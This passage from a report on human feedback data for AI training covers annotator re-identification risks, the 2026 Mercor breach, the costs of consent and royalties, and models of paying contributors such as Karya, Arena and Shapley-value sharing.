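A similar attack on preference data would need an outside record of some of K-7712's choices. If everyone judged the same pairs and each person independently had a 60% chance of choosing A, two people would agree on a pair 52% of the time. Among 900,000 people, the number on Outlier, on average fewer than one other person would match K-7712 on 21 choices in a row (900,000 × 0.52^21 ≈ 0.98). If the questions were easier and 90% of people chose the same answer, it would take about 70 choices. In practice, only a few people judge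 each pair, so knowing which pairs K-7712 saw could be enough to identify them. A leaked screen recording would show both the pairs and the choices.

Survey profiles make participants even easier to identify. PRISM has four Sikh participants and eight who lived in the Netherlands, so an acquaintance who knew a few more details could probably pick one of them out. Kirk and colleagues forbid attempts to identify participants. They also manually checked the 167 pieces of participants' writing that software had flagged for personal details, and found none. But the software looked for phone numbers and email addresses, so it could miss a story about a dispute at work from which a former colleague might recognise someone. The researchers accept that some risk of identification remains.

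A vendor can make contributors harder to recognize and still let them withdraw. It can leave written comments out of the data it delivers, since standard reward-model training doesn't use them, and give the month instead of the exact date. It can also change each person's public code every 20 records or so, because the registry can still use its key to find all of that person's codes. An attacker would then have fewer records per code to average, though similar habits might still link two codes to the same person.

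These measures would make the data less useful for research. Ghafouri and colleagues could measure annotators' consistency only because they could group each person's ratings, and PRISM was built to connect ratings with profiles. To allow such studies, the publisher could give the full data to researchers who sign an agreement and give everyone else a version with changing codes and no profiles.

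Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate individual annotators, including how they explain their decisions. With the best method, another AI model matched the imitation to the right annotator about 56% of the time on the paraphrase data, and 33% on the other dataset, where random guessing would again give 25%. Chen and colleagues recommend using such models only with appropriate consent. Few people who agree to compare answers would expect the buyer to build a model that can keep annotating in their style, so the consent record above lists this as a separate use.

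### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers broke into the systems of Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. The code was designed to steal login details from systems that installed it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data.

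The amount of data taken is in dispute. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have as much as four terabytes and published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan couldn't confirm how the group had obtained them. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint against Mercor alleging that the hackers took about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity checks. Bindley counted at least seven class actions within weeks. The material allegedly exposed also includes facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

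Mercor (2026) concluded in June that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraud. It didn't give a number, though 1% would be nearly 50,000 people. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor denies the lawsuits' allegations, which also cover how it monitored contractors and shared their data.

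Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but didn't tell individuals what the hackers had taken from them until 25 and 26 June, nearly three months after the intrusion. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring, which is useful to someone whose Social Security number has leaked, but much less so to someone whose face scan or recorded interview has. According to Teiss, Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review. Mercor says that "all frontier labs" have increased their work with it, presumably not counting Meta.

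The breach is a good reason to collect less data, but a weaker reason not to record who contributed. A list with a name, an email address and a code for each of five million people would be about one gigabyte, at 200 bytes per person. Lapsus$ claimed to have 4,000 times as much. The most sensitive material in the allegations came from recruitment, identity checks and monitoring, and a vendor may hold all of it even if it offers neither credit nor withdrawal.

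A thief who had both the registry's list and a published dataset could still put a name to every judgment in the dataset. The registry should run on separate systems from the rest of the company, so that one set of stolen login details doesn't open both. Once the registry has checked someone's identity, it can delete any passport or face scan and record only that the person passed.

It can also delete the link when the period for withdrawal ends. In the example, the registry would erase K-7712's entry after 3 March 2028, and destroy the project's secret key once the last contributor's deadline had passed. K-7712 would then be unable to withdraw, but a thief could no longer use the list to find K-7712's judgments. K-7712 could keep the credit, because the list of pseudonyms does not depend on the key. Two years is probably long enough for withdrawal, because preference data dates quickly.

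## Would feedback with consent and provenance pay for itself?

A vendor that keeps consent records, handles withdrawals and shares later income with contributors has higher costs than one that has contributors sign over all rights with a click. It recovers the extra cost only if someone pays more for the data, or if it avoids a larger loss, such as unusable work or a lawsuit. Under the assumptions below, the extra cost is about a sixth of the price of an ordinary dataset. Some foundations and governments already pay for better terms, but there is much less evidence that AI developers would.

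### What human feedback costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay vendors, but vendors advertise what they pay annotators. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the job site AITraining.jobs, listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, compares median rates across platforms.

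| Type of work | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| All work in English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

Part of the gap is because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the worst for the same kind of work. Individual offers can be higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers that rate in October.

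### The cost of 100,000 comparisons

This invented example uses three rates from the job site: $12, the lowest for work in English; $50, the overall median; and $180, the highest for medicine. It assumes the following.

- **Basic price.** 500 annotators make 200 comparisons each, at six minutes per comparison, or 10,000 hours in all. The vendor adds 40% to their pay for its own costs and profit.
- **Consent records.** The vendor pays each annotator for half an hour to read the terms and choose permitted uses. It also spends $40,000 on software and legal advice.
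- **Withdrawals.** Ten annotators withdraw within two years. Answering them costs $1,000 and issuing eight new releases costs $8,000. The vendor also replaces their 2,000 comparisons at the original price.
- **Royalty.** The vendor gives annotators 5% of the price and spends $1,000 on transfers.

| Cost | $12 an hour | $50 an hour | $180 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic price | $168,000 | $700,000 | $2,520,000 |
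| Consent records | $43,000 | $52,500 | $85,000 |
| Withdrawals | $12,400 | $23,000 | $59,400 |
| Royalty | $9,400 | $36,000 | $127,000 |
| Total added | $64,800 (39%) | $111,500 (16%) | $271,400 (11%) |

Better terms raise costs by the largest percentage on the cheapest work, because software and lawyers cost the same whatever the annotators earn. A vendor that reuses the software and legal work for a second project would add only about 10% to the cost in the middle case.

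The withdrawal costs are low because the developer leaves the ten people's records out of its next model and doesn't recall the current one. Repeating the later training stages of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost roughly $440,000, as estimated earlier, which is about four times as much as all the extras in the middle column. The developer would also have to test the new model and move its customers to it. Few buyers would accept a contract that let any annotator trigger this.

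### Who might pay the difference

Developers have good reason to want clear rights to their data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Spending $111,500 makes sense if it removes a 1% chance of losing more than about $11 million. But books have obvious owners, whereas probably nobody owns a click. An ordinary contract also gives the developer stronger rights than a consent record would, because the annotator can never withdraw. Developers who want clear rights therefore have reason to pay for provenance, especially for written answers, but also to resist withdrawal. A short withdrawal window that closes before delivery, like PRISM's, would suit them better than an open-ended right.

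Hospitals, banks and other regulated customers may ask where a model's training data came from. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to track where their data comes from. A description of the workforce and its terms might be enough for that, without giving people credit or letting them withdraw their feedback. No one has shown that these customers would pay more for a model trained on feedback with consent.

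The evidence of willingness to pay is strongest for foundations and governments. The Gates Foundation gave Karya, an Indian non-profit data vendor, $2.1 million two weeks after Karya started. Karya also works with the Indian government on languages that commercial buyers neglect. These funders want to raise incomes and improve public services as well as obtain data, so their willingness to pay is little evidence of what an AI company would do.

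Better terms might also produce better data. Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, told TIME in 2023 that Karya's relatively high wages improve quality, and that the data she receives from it typically has an error rate below 1%. Bali is an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, and she wasn't describing a controlled comparison. In a 2009 experiment, Mason and Watts found that paying crowdworkers more led them to do more work but not better work. Both cases concern pay, so they don't show what consent or credit would add. A vendor could test that by giving two groups the same tasks and pay but offering the better terms to only one.

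The buyer would have to discard far fewer comparisons to cover the cost this way alone. Suppose a buyer normally discards 20% of the comparisons in the middle column, so that each usable one costs $8.75. With the extras, the buyer could discard no more than about 7% to pay the same per usable comparison. A drop that large is conceivable, given how much of the early batches buyers throw out. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

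### Karya's royalties

Karya is an unusual vendor because it promises workers income after the first sale. Most of them record, transcribe or translate Indian languages on their phones, and some now judge chatbots' answers. Pay starts at $5 an hour for reading aloud and rises to $25 for the most technical tasks, according to NDTV.

In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chopra, who runs Karya, explains how workers are paid when a dataset is sold more than once. If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft then buys the same dataset for $100, the workers receive all of it. TIME reported that Karya divides this money according to the hours each person put in. The terms are in the Karya Public License, which Storyboard18 describes in *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*.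 Karya says workers "own their data", though Chopra calls this ownership "in principle". In practice it gives them a claim on income, which is different from a right to stop a sale.

The first buyer gets a low price because it has to accept that competitors can buy the same data. Chopra estimates that an exclusive dataset would sell for about ten times as much. On those figures, workers might do better without royalties. If Karya sold the dataset exclusively for $1,000 and passed on its usual 75%, workers would get $750 at once. If the first sale were for $100 instead, they would need seven resales to get more than that.

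By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 people, an average of no more than $22 each. Earnings varied widely, and one worker had earned $2,762. The headline figures don't report royalties. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion article by two Indian academics, Annamalai and Sanjaya, calls the royalty payments "thin" without giving an amount. It adds that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright to avoid tracking continuing claims.

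Some of Karya's biggest projects couldn't produce much resale income anyway. Nearly 48,000 people worked on Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, was to become open source. Developers wouldn't have to pay for a dataset they could download for free. Karya's workers also judge Claude's answers in seven Indian languages for Anthropic, but another developer would have little use for judgments of a competitor's model.

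Most preference data has the same problem, and it also goes out of date quickly, whereas a recording of someone speaking Marathi may sell for years. A vendor of comparisons would therefore do better to pay a fixed share of the first sale, as in the example above, than to promise income from resales.

Karya has survived and is growing fast, with wage payments in 2025 6.8 times those of 2024. *Karya*, an April 2026 assessment by the Mulago Foundation, one of its funders, reported that it was winning contracts against for-profit competitors while keeping about 30% of the contracts' value. Paying well evidently hasn't priced it out of the market. But the average worker's household had gained only about $21 on an income of $400. Karya also still relies on grants. In 2023 they covered the salaries of all its full-time staff. Chopra said in 2025 that client projects break even, but he was still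 using donations to expand and to pay for work that clients wouldn't fund.

### Free tokens and unpaid votes

OpenAI gives eligible organisations up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones in exchange for sharing their prompts and answers. Customers in the lower usage tiers get a quarter of that. Organisations that share their evaluations, which are tests of how well a model does their tasks, can run seven a week free. They can stop sharing at any time.

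If a million tokens cost $5, a customer that used its full allowance on the larger models every day would save about $1,800 a year. The customer gets this saving even if the prompts came from its own users, and it has to confirm that it has permission to share them. The offer was still open in late 2026, though only for models up to the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI evidently considers this data worth paying for, and it asks these customers first, while ChatGPT users whose chats it trains on by default don't get the allowance.

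Arena has built a much larger business on votes from people it rewards only with free access to models. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of those votes to developers and other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

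Arena says tens of millions of people visit each month. If 20 million of them shared its entire annual revenue, they would get $5 each, which is probably less than free use of several leading models is worth to a regular visitor. Most visitors therefore lose little by going unpaid. Someone who casts thousands of careful votes has a better claim to recognition, and Arena could offer them public credit, or payment once they pass some number of votes.

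Yupp, a competitor of Arena, offered free models and let users turn credits earned for ratings into small cash payments. It attracted 1.3 million users and some paying AI developers, but closed on 31 March 2026 because it hadn't found enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). The payments may have contributed to its closure, but Arena also had a head start and a leaderboard that the industry followed. Prolific, which charges researchers for access to paid participants, has been in business since 2014, so paying people for ratings can work when the customer pays for each study.

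Cooperatives would give contributors a vote as well as an income. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members decide which research projects may use their health data, but it doesn't pay them. None of the large feedback vendors is a cooperative. Tattle, an Indian group that built a dataset of slurs with feminist contributors, has considered selling it to social media platforms and sharing the income. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes the group's worry that this might make it just another outsourcing vendor. According to the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, the University of Pretoria has tried a licence for African language data that is free for users in developing countries but requires users in richer ones to give something back, such as money or expertise.

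*MM-Food-100K* (2025) describes a more ambitious design by Codatta, a data platform. Buyers would pay as their models earn money, and Codatta would use provenance records to divide a share among contributors. This would lower the buyer's initial cost, but contributors would have to wait for payment and might get none if the product failed.

| Arrangement | What contributors get | Position in late 2026 |
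|---|---|---|
| Karya | Wages and all resale income | Growing, with help from grants |
| OpenAI's data sharing | Free tokens for the customer | Still on offer |
| Arena | Free use of models | $100 million in annualised revenue by June |
| Yupp | Free use of models and small payments | Closed |
| Prolific | Payment for each study | In business |
| Codatta | A promised share of revenue | Design published, payouts unproven |

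### Data as labor

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra et al., 2018) argues that technology companies treat data as capital, which people produce as a by-product of using a service and which belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated data as labor, they would pay the people who produce it, who would then have a reason to supply more and better data. In an article the same year, Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, proposed organisations that would negotiate for their members, much as a union does.

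Paid annotators already get wages, so for them the question is how much they should get and whether they should keep a stake in the results. Many other people whose data AI companies buy are paid nothing. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators.

The main objection is that one person adds almost nothing. As the example of K-7712's 15 choices showed, a large dataset produces nearly the same reward model without any given annotator. Suppose the comparisons of *n* people are worth this much to a developer:

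value = $40 million × n / (n + 10)

The first few people add much more to the dataset's value than later ones do. With 500 people, the dataset is worth $39.2 million. The table shows what the developer loses if some of them leave and it can't replace them.

| People who leave | Developer's loss | Loss per person who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 250 | $754,000 | $3,000 |
| 450 | $5.9 million | $13,100 |
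| All 500 | $39.2 million | $78,400 |

In the middle column of the cost example, the developer paid $1,400 for each person's work, including the vendor's share. One person threatening to leave has almost no power to get more, because losing them would cost the developer only about $1,500. All 500 acting together could ask for far more, even though their work would be no better.

But a union needs nearly everyone to join. If half the annotators leave, the developer loses only 2% of the value, and it can hire replacements, often in another country. Competition law may also be an obstacle. American freelancers who agree on prices risk breaking it, although the EU has accepted many collective agreements by self-employed people since 2022. Journalists at *Le Monde*, where the union is strong, obtained a quarter of the newspaper's income from AI deals, which *The Economics of AI Training Data*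 calls a notable exception. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) suggests that unions or professional associations could set standard royalties, so that nobody has to bargain alone.

Scarce experts have more bargaining power, even without a union. If only five people could do the work, losing one would cost $1.9 million by the same formula. This helps explain why a developer might pay a specialist lawyer $400 an hour.

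Dividing a royalty fairly is a separate difficulty. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to every possible group of the others:

share of person i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group without person *i*, |S| is its size, and v is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The shares add up to the whole value, so if everyone contributes equally, each of the 500 gets $78,400, before allowing for what the developer's own engineers and computers contributed. But the exact method requires the value of a model for every possible group, and 500 people form more than 10^150 groups. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) also favours royalties but warns that methods that need little computation and rely on similar text are probably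 too inaccurate to determine anyone's pay. Karya's rule, which divides the money by hours worked, is much easier to apply and explain.

### AI judges, automatic checks and secrecy

An AI model can compare two answers for about a cent, assuming 2,000 tokens at $5 per million. A human comparison costs $7.00 in the middle column, or $8.12 with the extras. Where an AI judge is good enough, a developer will use it whether or not annotators have good terms, so consent affects costs only where developers still need people. Lambert notes that many new teams already skip human preference data.

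Automatic checks have replaced some human judgments but created demand for others. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work that a model can use to grade many answers. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about Mercor's workers, describes this as a multibillion-dollar effort.

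Grading criteria suit a system of credit and royalties better than clicks do, because they take hours to write and often contain enough original text for copyright to protect them. They also don't depend on one version of a model, so they could keep their value longer.

Demand for experts remained strong in late 2026. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and was looking for Chinese developers as clients. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Mercor has an interest in finding such gaps because it sells the work that would fill them. But the advertised rates also suggest that experts are still hard to replace.

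Strong demand doesn't make any one person's position secure. The iFeng article describes a former journalist, Katya, who joined a Mercor project to write prompts, model answers and grading criteria. Her managers didn't name the client. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. The client evidently wanted expertise, since hundreds of people had been working on the project, but it hadn't committed to keeping any of them.

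Developers' secrecy is a bigger obstacle to royalties than to consent. A vendor can keep a private register of who agreed to what without revealing anything about the developer's next model. But if royalties depend on what a model earns, someone has to check which models used the data and how much they earned. The developer could let an outside auditor do this, or avoid the need for an audit by agreeing to a fixed share of the data's sale price, which the vendor already knows.

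### Work that may belong to a former employer

Some AI developers now want documents from people's earlier jobs as well as their judgment. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (2025), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers turn to companies' former employees because the companies are reluctant to hand over data that could automate their business. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, according to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026).

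Mercor has gone further by offering money for such material. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes Mercor asking visual effects artists for production files with camera and motion data. Mercor told the Journal that it "does not buy intellectual property", but its messages included the phrase "looking to purchase".

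A former employer probably owns much of this work, and confidentiality agreements may cover the rest, so the artist can agree to sell a file without having the right to sell it. If the vendor's contract resembles Moonvalley's, the artist would also have to cover the vendor's legal costs. The artist, who is least able to afford a lawsuit, carries much of the risk of supplying the vendor with valuable data.

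This is nearly the opposite of K-7712's clicks, which almost nobody else could claim but are worth only a few dollars each. It also casts doubt on whether developers will routinely pay for clear ownership, since at least some seek material whose ownership is doubtful when it is valuable enough. A vendor that wanted to buy past work properly would ask for the employer's written permission before accepting a file and pay the employer a share. Judging by Foody's account, many employers would refuse.
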